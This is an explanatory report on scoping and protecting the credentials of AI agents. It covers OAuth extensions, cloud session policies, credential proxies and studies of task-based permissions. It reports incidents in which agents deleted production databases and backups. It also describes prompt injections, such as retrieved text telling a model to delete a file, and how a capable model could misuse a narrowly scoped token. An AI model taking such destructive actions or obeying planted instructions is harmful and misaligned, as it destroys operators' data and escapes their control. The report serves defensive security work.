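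| Emails deleted | No effect: the mailbox was outside the sandbox | No effect if the task included deleting emails | Only an instruction; an enforced gate was enough |

These judgements rely on public accounts, which can be wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 incident reports, corrected 76 of them and found two that conflicted with their sources. One of the two concerned the loss of a finished season of a Swedish television show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to the production server had deleted the season, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed "the human factor".

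Wang and colleagues also tested whether the causes named in such reports could produce the harm. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the suspected cause. One was the July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. In the rebuilt version, the agent had to fix a bug in a project whose tests used the live database. Current models wiped live records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the live records stayed intact in all 15 sessions.

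Across all the rebuilt incidents, agents using five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. These figures show that an agent's surroundings contribute a great deal to the harm, but they don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because each situation had already gone wrong once. Only 10 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm involved an attacker. The models caused no harm in the tests when the user had to confirm actions, though an engineer with a long queue of requests may review them less carefully.

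### Would better models solve the problem?

Better models may not make these mistakes too rare to matter. PocketOS was already using a flagship model with written safety rules, and the developer who lost a database in July complained that weaker models had never done this. One person's experience doesn't show that stronger models are more dangerous, but some of these incidents took skill. A weaker agent might not have been able to reconstruct Microsoft's GitHub login.

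Some mistakes also happen because the model lacks information, and a better model may lack it too. In the Replit reconstruction, running the tests was sensible for anyone who didn't know the tests used the live database. When Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, reaching 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm was between 83% and 98%. A more capable model might look for such hazards without a warning, but it would have to find them before it acts.

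Even if mistakes do become rarer, the total damage also depends on how many actions the agent takes and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month and makes one serious mistake. Its operator switches to a model that errs a fifth as often, and has it take 10,000 actions a month. The agent now makes two serious mistakes a month. If its credential can still delete the whole database, each mistake can do as much harm as before.

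How much damage a mistake does depends largely on the systems around the model. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares the Replit and PocketOS cases with one at DataTalks.Club, where an agent deleted a production database and its automatic snapshots in February 2026. In all three cases, the data was recovered from a layer that the agent couldn't reach. At DataTalks.Club, this was a snapshot that AWS's support team held internally.

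Kaya and colleagues also ran agents on nine database systems with their default settings. After seeing the first results, they added a count of the trials that permanently lost original records. The share of such trials ranged from zero on Cassandra to 11% on Valkey. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. Part of Valkey's figure came from how the researchers had arranged their data.

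Losses also varied by model, from 3.0% of trials with the best to 16.8% with the worst. These figures use the study's main measure, which also counted the loss of a backup copy. All the models were small, so the rates may not apply to leading ones, but operators still have reason to prefer a more reliable model.

The reliability an agent needs depends on the action. If a mistaken restart costs the shop a minute of sales, a low error rate may justify letting the agent restart services unattended. Microsoft's engineers expect more actions to meet this standard as models improve. The same error rate could be unacceptable for deleting the customer table, especially if its only backup is on the same disk.

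## How is a credential limited to one task?

PocketOS created a token to manage web domains, and its agent used that token to delete a database. A token is a string that a program sends with a request to show that it has permission. To limit a token to one task, the issuer must write the limits in a form the receiving service understands, and the service must check them on every request.

A token can name the person the agent is working for, the program that will use the token, and the service that should accept it. It can specify an operation and the resource it applies to. It can also expire, work only once, or require proof that the sender is the program that received it. Deciding which limits suit a task is a separate problem from enforcing them.

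### Three standards that express the limits

Many services already use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without their password, as when an application reads their calendar. OAuth is nearly two decades old (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). An authorization server issues the program a token, which other services accept. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has published three extensions that cover most of the limits an agent's token needs.

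*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines how a program can trade one token for another. For the checkout repair, the harness would send the authorization server a token that identifies the engineer, another that identifies the agent, and the name of the audience, which is the service that should accept the new token. The engineer's token can include a `may_act` field that lists who may act for the engineer, so the server can reject an agent that isn't on the list.

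The new token can then name the engineer as its subject and the agent as the acting party, which Jones and colleagues call delegation. If the harness sent only the engineer's token, that would be impersonation, and the receiving service couldn't tell the agent from the engineer. This would be a poor choice for the shop, because its logs would attribute the agent's restart to the engineer.

A broad token request can grant more access than the task needs. Jones and colleagues treat a request for several permissions at several services as a request for every permission at every service. If the harness asked for one token with `read` and `update` at both the log store and the orders database, the agent could also update the logs, which would undermine the evidence of what it had done. The harness can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each service.

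OAuth's original scope field is a list of words, which is enough for "read this profile" but not for a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396) adds a field called `authorization_details`, which contains structured objects. Each object has a type, and can list actions and identify a specific resource. The authorization server must refuse a request that contains an unknown type or field. If the harness misspelled the field that names the checkout service, it would get an error instead of a token that isn't limited to that service.

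The third extension, DPoP (RFC 9449), makes stolen tokens harder to use. Anyone who has an ordinary bearer token can use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, ties a token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The program keeps the private key, and the authorization server associates the token with the public key. For each request, the program signs a short proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token. The receiving service checks the signature against the token's public key. It can also remember the identifier for a while and reject a second request with the same proof.

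### A token for restarting the checkout

The token below would let the agent restart the checkout service. It is a JSON Web Token, a set of readable fields signed by the issuer. Changing any field invalidates the signature. The "service manager" is the system that restarts the shop's services.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
  "sub": "engineer-17",
  "act": { "sub": "repair-agent-4821" },
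  "aud": "https://service-manager.shop.example",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "jti": "restart-7f3a",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "HASH_OF_PUBLIC_KEY" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "service_control",
      "actions": ["restart"],
      "identifier": "checkout"
    }
  ]
}
```

| Field | Limit | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer | The shop's authorization server signed the token |
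| `sub` | Subject | The agent is working for engineer 17 |
| `act` | Acting party | Repair agent 4821 makes the request |
| `aud` | Audience | Only the service manager should accept the token |
| `iat`, `exp` | Expiry | The token is valid for 300 seconds, from 12:00 to 12:05 UTC on 5 December 2026 |
| `jti` | Number of uses | The service manager records this identifier and refuses it a second time |
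| `cnf` | Proof of possession | The sender must sign with the private key that matches this hash |
| `type` | Kind of permission | Determines which other fields the object may contain |
| `actions` | Operation | Restart, but not stop, delete or deploy |
| `identifier` | Resource | The checkout service |

None of the three extensions has a standard field for how many times a token may be used, so the shop would have to build the single-use rule into the service manager.

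Three wrong requests would fail for different reasons:

| Request | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Restart the payments service | The service manager compares the target with `identifier`, which is `checkout` |
| Change an order in the orders database | The database looks for its own address in `aud` and finds the service manager's |
| Restart checkout from another computer with a copy of the token | The sender doesn't have the private key, so its proof doesn't match `cnf` |

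These refusals depend on the services as much as on the token. Fett and colleagues warn that a service that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept the token without proof, because such services normally ignore fields they don't recognise. Likewise, a service manager that ignored `authorization_details` could restart anything. Before relying on such a token, the shop should send all three wrong requests and confirm that each one fails.

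DPoP's proof also doesn't cover the contents of the request. This hardly matters for the restart, because the token itself names the service. But when the agent corrects the order, someone able to alter the request in transit could change the currency without invalidating the proof. Fett and colleagues rely on the connection's encryption to prevent such changes.

### Session policies in the cloud

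Cloud providers have their own ways to narrow a credential. In AWS, a program can assume a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receive temporary credentials for one session. When it does so, it can attach a session policy that limits those credentials further. The session then has only the permissions that appear in both places:

*effective permissions = role ∩ session policy*

AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives an example with a storage area called `productionapp`. The role can list, read, write and delete files there, but the session policy allows only listing, reading and writing, so the session can't delete anything. Adding another permission to the session policy would have no effect unless the role already had it.

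An operator can therefore keep one broad maintenance role and generate a narrow session policy for each task, instead of creating a new role each time. For the checkout repair, the role might cover every service, while the session policy would allow only a restart of checkout.

There is an exception to the rule. Some AWS resources have their own policies, which can also grant access. If such a policy names the role, the session policy still limits what it grants. But if it names the session itself, AWS adds its permissions after creating the session:

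*effective permissions = resource policy ∪ (role ∩ session policy)*

An operator who checks only the role and the session policy could miss this extra access. An explicit denial in any of the policies overrides a grant, so a rule on the resource that forbids deletion is a useful safeguard.

The session policy is also optional. If the agent could assume the role itself, it could leave the policy out and get all of the role's permissions. The harness or another trusted service should request the session, and the agent should have no permission to assume the role.

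### A token inside the microVM

The simplest way to use a limited token is to put it in the microVM, where the agent's tools can find it. The tools then work as usual, and the operator has no extra service to run. AWS's setup for Claude Managed Agents does this with short-term credentials for the microVM's AWS role. The customer's main Anthropic key never reaches AWS's computers, which limits what a thief could take.

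The agent's scripts and packages run in the same microVM as those tools, so they can usually read the same credentials. A malicious package could copy a token and send it to any address the egress control allows. A short token lifetime limits how long the copy works, but the package may be able to request new credentials for as long as the microVM runs, which can be eight hours.

DPoP makes a copied token harder to use elsewhere. But Fett and colleagues acknowledge that its security guarantee fails when an attacker can run code alongside the program that holds the key. Even if the key is in hardware that won't export it, the attacker's code can use the hardware to sign new proofs, including proofs with future timestamps that can be taken away and used later. Their example is a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls.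 A receiving service can block proofs prepared this way by requiring each proof to contain an unpredictable value that the service has recently issued. The attacker's code could still send harmful requests from inside the microVM, where an agent runs unreviewed code all the time.

### A credential proxy outside it

Microsoft follows a stricter rule for Azure SRE Agent: the sandbox may use credentials but never possess them. Its engineers didn't have to rewrite the agent's command-line tools to achieve this. The tools ask for a credential in the normal way, but receive an opaque handle, a stand-in that is useless anywhere except at Microsoft's proxy. When the agent pushes code to GitHub, the process works like this:

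1. The agent runs `git push` in the microVM. Git asks for a credential and gets a handle.
2. Git sends its request with the handle, and the request reaches the proxy outside the microVM.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the tool call now running, that the request is going to the right repository, that it performs the approved operation, and that the handle is unused.
4. If every check passes, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.
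5. The handle stops working when the request is complete.

The destination check limits a handle to a specific repository, so it doesn't work for another repository in the same organisation or for a public post on GitHub. An egress rule that allows GitHub can't distinguish between these destinations. The operation check is equally narrow, so a handle for pushing one branch can't change the repository's settings.

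Code in the microVM can still read the handle, but the real credential never enters the microVM's files or memory, the model's context, or the logs. The proxy also renews tokens, so the agent has no reason to look for a replacement when one expires.

Anthropic stores credentials in a secure vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls a tool through Model Context Protocol (MCP), the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy finds the matching credential in the vault and calls the outside service. The harness never receives the credential either, so a flaw in the harness is less likely to expose it. Microsoft describes limiting its handle to one call, but Anthropic doesn't describe such a limit for its session token, so someone who obtained the token might be able to make other calls in the same session.

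For Git, Anthropic instead uses a repository's access token to copy the repository while setting up the sandbox, and configures Git so that later pushes and pulls work without the agent handling the token. But many Git setups store the token in a file that any local program can read. Anthropic says generated code can't reach its tokens, but doesn't explain how its Git setup ensures this.

Operators can also buy this kind of proxy. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists Vercel and Cloudflare among the sandbox providers that work with its service. Vercel's firewall adds credentials at the network boundary, and Cloudflare has a similar feature.

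To distinguish a push to one branch from a change of settings, a proxy has to decrypt the request and understand the service's protocol, and somebody has to update its rules as services change. The proxy also has access to every credential the agents use, so a flaw in it could be worse than a leak from a single microVM. The shop might reasonably start with a proxy for the few systems where a stolen credential would do the most harm.

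### Why not rely on narrow scope alone?

Anthropic calls narrow scope an obvious way to limit the harm from a stolen token, but says it "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", which may stop being true as models become more capable. Anthropic worries most that an attacker with the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

Suppose a token permits only changes to the checkout service's configuration file. The file might determine which program the service runs, and the service might have access to the customer table. A capable model could then use the token to make the service run a program that reads the table. To prevent this, the person who chose the token's scope would have had to foresee it.

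Keeping the token outside the sandbox prevents the agent from taking it or trying it on other services. But the proxy still forwards any harmful request that its rules permit. If those rules allowed changes to the configuration file, the agent could do the same thing through the proxy without seeing the token. At PocketOS, a proxy with the account-wide token and a rule that allowed all requests to Railway would also have forwarded the deletion.

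Anthropic's argument is a good reason to hide credentials, but it doesn't make narrow scope less important, because the proxy's rules are a kind of scope. Whoever writes them has to guess what a capable model could do with a permitted request, just as they would when scoping a credential. Microsoft's engineers use both methods and still write that "neither guarantee prevents an authorized action from being wrong".

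### Renewal and revocation

A five-minute token is enough for a restart, but the whole repair might take two hours. The proxy can get a new token for each call by exchanging the engineer's login again. Once the login expires, the proxy needs a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. Jones and colleagues expect that servers usually won't issue one when exchanging temporary credentials, but allow it for work that continues after the user has left.

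A refresh token is more valuable to a thief than the access tokens it produces, so the proxy should hold it. The authorization server can also rotate the refresh token, replacing it after each use and cancelling the old one. If the server's reply is lost, the proxy has only a cancelled token and the agent stops in the middle of its task. A draft by Kumar (2026) includes rules for limited recovery from this failure.

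Automatic renewal can also defeat the purpose of a short token lifetime. If the proxy renews a five-minute token whenever it expires, the agent has permanent access. Before each renewal, the proxy should check that the task is still open and that the engineer still has the necessary permissions. For a write that needs approval, it makes sense to issue the token after the approver accepts, since a token issued earlier could expire while the request waits for approval.

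Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires, for instance because the agent has started restarting the wrong services. Cancelling the old token after a token exchange doesn't automatically cancel the new one, because Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the two. If the shop cancels the engineer's login at 12:01, the restart token in the example could still work until 12:05.

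The shop could close this gap by having the service manager check each token with the authorization server before accepting it (introspection). That adds a network request to every call, and the service manager can't work normally when the authorization server is down. With a credential proxy, the operator can set the proxy to stop replacing the task's handles with credentials, which blocks the next request without changing the receiving services. Neither method undoes a restart that has already begun.

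### When an agent delegates to another

An agent may give a sub-agent part of its task, such as searching the checkout logs. If the agent passes on its own token, the sub-agent can also restart the service. The agent could instead exchange its token for one that only permits reading the logs.

The new token would name the sub-agent as the acting party and could list the main agent as an earlier party, nested inside the same field. A longer chain would add more layers. But Jones and colleagues say that a service must ignore the earlier parties when it decides whether to grant access, so the chain serves as a record for investigators. If the shop doesn't want a certain agent to delegate database work, the authorization server has to enforce this when it issues the token.

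The authorization server also has to make sure the sub-agent's token is narrower, and there is no general method for this. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that the meaning of a permission depends on the service. For example, `write` might include `read` at one service but not at another. The server therefore needs comparison rules for each type of permission.

Several people have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, argue that services have no common rules for extending a delegation chain or checking that it is genuine. They define six options, including some that disclose only part of the chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that token types represent the acting party inconsistently and that there is no agreed way to mark whether it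 is a person or an agent.

People delegate to agents too, and a shared agent may work for people with different permissions. Microsoft's rule lets the environment narrow a caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. The caller's role determines which credentials the proxy may supply and which tools and memory the agent has. If an employee may view the shop's logs but not restart its services, the agent would be unable to restart them for that employee, even if it had done so for an engineer an hour earlier.

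### Secrets in the results

A credential proxy protects the credentials sent with requests, but replies can contain other credentials. The checkout logs might include a password that a developer printed by mistake. Some Azure commands are meant to return a connection string, which may contain a database's address and password.

Such a secret gets around the limits described above. The agent could use the password to log in to the database directly, without a handle, if the network allowed the connection. A narrow scope excludes commands that retrieve keys, but the agent still needs to read logs and configuration files. An operator could also have the proxy refuse any request with a credential that the proxy didn't supply. This might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, since the agent had found the token it used in a file.

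Microsoft's engineers claim only that their pilot filter for tool results catches "recognized secrets", so it offers partial protection. Many access keys have a distinctive format that a program can find, but a password such as `bluebird` looks like any other word. If a secret gets through, the safest response is to replace it.

### The state of the standards

The three OAuth extensions are approved standards, but none was designed for AI agents. The IETF is now working on guidance for agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to them instead of inventing a new protocol. The draft's six contributors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with the identity of programs, adopted the draft. Adoption means that the group has agreed to develop the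 text, not that the text is a standard. By September 2026, a successor had replaced the draft.

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two unrelated ones that are both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other is now contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation, a separate standards body. The IETF's OAuth group also discussed agents at a series of meetings in autumn 2026, and at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco a session on tracing delegation explored the subject further, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

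*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose contributors include engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, covers agents that act under their own identity. Today, an administrator may have to register each new agent with every service it uses. Under the proposal, the administrator would configure a service once to trust the platform that runs the agents. The platform would then sign a statement identifying each agent, and the service's own policy would determine what access it gets. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, but *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic already supports it in beta. The draft doesn't cover agents that act for a user, so the checkout repair would still need some form of delegation.

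MCP's authorization rules changed on 28 July 2026. Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six refinements to MCP's use of OAuth and a related login standard, including changes for long-running work. An MCP connection can involve several clients, tool servers and authorization servers, so one aim is to clarify which of them trusts which. Authorization at the start of a connection may still not be enough. Microsoft's engineers found that a tool server could add to what its tools did after the engineers had approved it, and that the protocol could not detect the change. They have since closed this gap in their own system.

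For now, an operator also has to define some of the permission types. Rich authorization requests let a service define its own types, but Zehavi (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that programs have no standard way to look up what those types contain. For example, the shop would have to define and document the `service_control` type in the restart token, then write the code that enforces it in both the authorization server and the service manager.

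## Who decides what a task needs, and how much does narrow scoping prevent?

The token for restarting the checkout service was easy to write because its author already knew that the repair needed one restart of one service. Nobody knows that when the repair begins, because the engineer has only asked the agent to fix the checkout, and the agent finds the missing currency later, in the logs. But the agent needs a scope before it starts, and a company with many agents can't have an engineer write every scope by hand.

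There are three main ways to decide what an agent may do for a task. An operator can set a fixed limit for each role, so that every agent working for an engineer gets the same permissions. Before work begins, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) can predict from the task's description which permissions it needs. Or the services that receive the agent's calls can work out from the task exactly which calls to expect.

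| Method | What the agent could change during the checkout repair |
|---|---|
| Role limit | Everything an engineer may change, including the payments service |
| Task classifier | The kinds of thing the task seems to need, such as orders and services |
| Exact calls | The currency of one order, and the checkout service by restarting it |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to an agent's lasting identity. *SkillScope* (2026), which restricts the reusable packages of instructions and code that agents load, explains that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. A role-based limit would treat the action the same way in both tasks.

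### Role limits against task limits

In September 2026, Noyan compared role limits with a task classifier on 600 tasks for an invented software company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading source code, querying the database or emailing someone outside the company. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

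In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a language model wrote the tasks without seeing the list of permissions, then labelled each task with the permissions it needed in a separate step. One expert independently labelled 60 of the tasks and disagreed with the model about at least one permission in 20 of them. After reviewing those 20, the expert decided that the model had been right in ten and wrong in eight, and left two open. The labels seem reasonable, but that assessment rests on one person's judgement.

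Noyan gives each permission one to three points according to its risk, such as three for querying the database. The 15 permissions total 31 points, and a method's score is the share of those points that it withholds from an average task.

| Scope set by | Points withheld, out of 31 | Share withheld | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role limit | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
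| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

The score counts every permission withheld, including those the task needed, so a classifier that granted nothing would score 100%. But by Noyan's figures, the classifier let an average task keep 4.89 points, of which only 0.53 were unnecessary. Since the tasks needed at least the other 4.36, even a perfect classifier would have scored no more than about 86%.

Noyan's baseline is an agent with all 15 permissions. A company that already has role limits starts from 22.35 points instead of 31, and the classifier would remove 78% of those. Combining role limits with the classifier gained almost nothing over the classifier alone, and even this small gain was a mistake, because it came from two tasks in which the role limit removed a permission that the task needed.

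Role limits can be too narrow as well as too broad. In the first version of the dataset, 46 tasks needed a permission that their department didn't have. For instance, finance had no access to the issue tracker, although its staff would plausibly need it. Noyan widened some of the limits, clarified the company's policy in other cases and regenerated the tasks, which left three such conflicts.

Noyan also tried to ban risky combinations of permissions, such as querying the database and making web requests in the same task. With the classifier in place, the bans had no effect because the classifier never granted a banned pair. Without the classifier, the bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the points that three departments held, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks would have used only one permission of the pair, but were blocked because the department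 held both.

### When the classifier grants too little

The 21% of tasks that lacked a needed permission would either fail or stop to ask for it. A company that ran 1,000 similar tasks a day would have about 210 interruptions. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission, and precision should be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of grants that were necessary, calculated for each permission and then averaged.

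Noyan tested three classifiers. The first was RoBERTa-large, a small language model, which Noyan trained for this purpose in about 14 minutes. The second was Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, which received six worked examples. The third was a simple statistical method based on word frequencies.

| Classifier | Tasks given an unnecessary permission | Tasks denied a needed one | Precision |
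|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |

Noyan then varied how confident each classifier had to be before it granted a permission, but no setting met both parts of the standard. RoBERTa's strictest setting reached a precision of 0.941 but left 27% of tasks short of permissions. Claude Haiku's most generous setting left 10% short, just missing the limit, and its precision fell to 0.697. Noyan came closest by using a fixed list of allowed cases for one decision, whether to permit email to outsiders, which brought RoBERTa's precision to 0.940 and the share of tasks left short to 18%.

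Noyan blames the list of permissions more than the classifier. A single permission to read the database covers both harmless tables and customer records, and it made up a quarter of the unnecessary grants. Splitting it would probably reduce the excess. A finer list might not help with missing permissions, which were spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15 permissions. It could make them more common, since the classifier would have more to predict.

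These results are also weak evidence about production repairs. The list contains no permission to write to a database, because the invented company forbids agents to do so, and none to restart or deploy a service. The classifier reads only the opening request. In Noyan's example, an agent debugging a production incident at first seems to need only the issue tracker, but then has to read the source code and finally run some of it to reproduce the fault. The operator must either grant all of this access at the start or accept that the agent will get stuck.

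One answer is to set the scope in stages. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest authorising limited exploration first, then using what the agent learns to decide what else it needs. The shop could first let the agent read the checkout logs and look up orders. Once the agent had found the faulty order, it could request permission to correct that order and restart checkout.

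An operator can also measure the problem before enforcing any limits. In what Noyan calls observe-only mode, the agent keeps its full role permissions while the system records each call the classifier would have blocked. The shop could run this mode for a few weeks and see how many legitimate repairs would have failed.

### Authorising the exact calls

Even a permission that the task needs can be too broad. When an agent needs to make a bank transfer, the bank typically asks the user to permit transfers without specifying the amount or the recipient. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) that finer permissions can't fully solve this. A rule such as "transfers up to $500" still allows $499 when the user meant $100. OAuth now supports structured permissions that can specify an exact amount, but only if somebody knows it in advance. If the user asks to pay a quarter of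 a credit card balance, the amount isn't known until the card company reports the balance.

Their system, PAuth, treats the task itself as the authorisation. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, provided that the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles the request as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it without detection. Both banks receive the signed text.
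2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program. The bank analyses this program but never runs it.
3. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines the call this bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call this part a slice.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which also records which call produced the value.
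5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides it by four, and compares the result and the recipient with the agent's request.

In simplified form, Chase's slice looks like this:

```
balance = Citi.getBalance(my_citi_account)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(my_chase_account, my_citi_account, balance / 4)
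```

A request to transfer $301, or to pay anyone else, wouldn't match the slice, so Chase would ask the user about it. The agent can't make up a false balance because it can't forge Citi's signature.

The same method could catch a mistake that an ordinary scope misses, such as entering the wrong currency on the correct order. If the task were to copy the currency from the customer's invoice, the orders database could compare the agent's entry with a value signed by the invoicing service.

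Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 harmless tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, an existing set of agent tests. PAuth let all 100 run without asking the user anything, although 44 of them needed at least three calls. The researchers also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using a different tool, or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped each of these calls and asked the user for permission, so a call would still have gone through if the user had clicked "allow".

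The perfect result on harmless tasks also depended on their wording. In one original task, the agent had to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". The researchers rewrote it to give her name, her email address and the two channels. With the original wordings, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without user input, and PAuth correctly referred the other 29 to the user because their descriptions left out details it needed for its checks.

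PAuth doesn't require the agent to be trustworthy, but it does require the user's screen to show the real task and the connections to be secure. Each service has to report its own data truthfully, and its language model has to translate the task correctly. The user has to read every task carefully before submitting it. Every service also receives the full text of the task, which may reveal more than the user would like.

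The four language models that Sharma and colleagues tested translated every task correctly. If one did make an error, the researchers expect PAuth to hold up a legitimate call rather than permit a harmful one, because a wrong rule would have to match the attacker's amount and recipient by chance. That argument is convincing for most errors, but not for one that drops a condition. If Chase's model left out the $1,000 minimum balance, the agent could make the payment with only $800 in the account, without anyone being asked.

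Requests for production repairs are often too vague for this approach. "Fix the checkout" doesn't imply any particular change, so PAuth would probably refer both the correction and the restart to the engineer. The agent could instead investigate first and then submit a precise task, such as setting the currency of one order to euros and restarting checkout. An engineer who reads that task before signing it is doing much the same job as someone who approves writes.

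An exact specification can also lose detail before it reaches the service. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that lets an agent send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and still delivers a message to Bob, because the credential doesn't limit who can receive mail. Either the service has to receive the full restriction, or something in front of the service, such as the credential proxy, has to enforce it. Sharma and colleagues likewise suggest a trusted proxy for services that don't support PAuth.

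### What a narrow scope does when the model is fooled

Noyan and Sharma et al. mainly tested how to find the right scope. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, started with correct scopes and measured how much harm they prevented after a prompt injection. In one example, a user asks for a summary of `report.txt`, and the model retrieves text that contains an instruction to delete the file.

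Hagverdiyev's test had 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Five small models ran each scenario ten times. After a model read the planted text, the test program saved the model's next request and sent it unchanged to the service under several kinds of credential, resetting the data each time. The broad token was valid for the task but allowed any action. The scoped token allowed only the actions and resources the task needed. Two further versions added proof of possession or a separate policy-checking program.

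Sending the same request with each token removes one source of chance from the comparison. If a model had started afresh with each token, it might have tried to delete the file with the broad token but only read it with the scoped one. The scoped token would then have looked effective even though it had blocked nothing.

| Model | Requests outside the task | Harmful requests carried out with the broad token | With any scoped token |
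|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 of 1,280 decisions (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 of 1,267 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 of 1,280 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 of 1,277 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 of 1,270 (8.9%) | 0 |

In total, the models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and the service carried out 1,649 of them with the broad token. The others failed for unrelated reasons.

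This result measures containment. The scoped token stopped the service from carrying out the request, but it didn't make any model less likely to follow the planted text, since the request was the same in every condition. Models also didn't always continue safely after the service refused a request. With the basic scoped token, Qwen3 4B did so after all 113 refusals, but Mistral 7B did so after only 83 of 154. None of the models caused harm on the attempt after a refusal, but Hagverdiyev didn't check whether they finished the user's task.

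The zeros confirm that the check worked. As Hagverdiyev acknowledges, they are what one would expect from a service that correctly compares each request with a list. The rates for the broad token show how often the check was needed, but only for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. A stronger model might follow crude planted instructions less often, but the check would work the same way for a model of any size.

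The researcher also wrote the scopes with full knowledge of each task, which a real operator wouldn't have. The service never refused a legitimate request after the models had read the planted text. Noyan's classifier had to predict the scopes from the task descriptions, and it gave about a fifth of the tasks too little access. An operator who sets scopes automatically can therefore expect some legitimate requests to be refused and some harmful ones to be allowed because the scope is too broad.

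Hagverdiyev also ran a small test on six AgentDojo tasks. AgentDojo scored the attack as successful in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and none of 24 with the scoped one. The model completed its assigned task in only five of the broad-token runs and six of the scoped-token runs, so this test adds little to the main result.

Even a correct scope can allow harm. In one of Hagverdiyev's pilot tests, a model made a legitimate payment twice, and the scope allowed both payments because it didn't include the number the user wanted. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar case, in which an agent that is allowed to buy one item delegates the purchase to two others. Each stays within its one-item limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system needs a shared record where an agent reserves the purchase before making it.

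Injected text can also lead an agent to misuse a permission that the task needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) considers a team of coding agents in which one repairs the code and another runs the tests. The repair requires permission to change source files. If the whole team shares one scope, the agent that runs the tests also has this permission, and misleading text in the test results could lead it to change the code. Giving each agent its own scope prevents this, though the repair agent still needs the permission.

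### Too much or too little

Operators have often granted more permissions than needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a cloud security vendor that found accounts using only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub.

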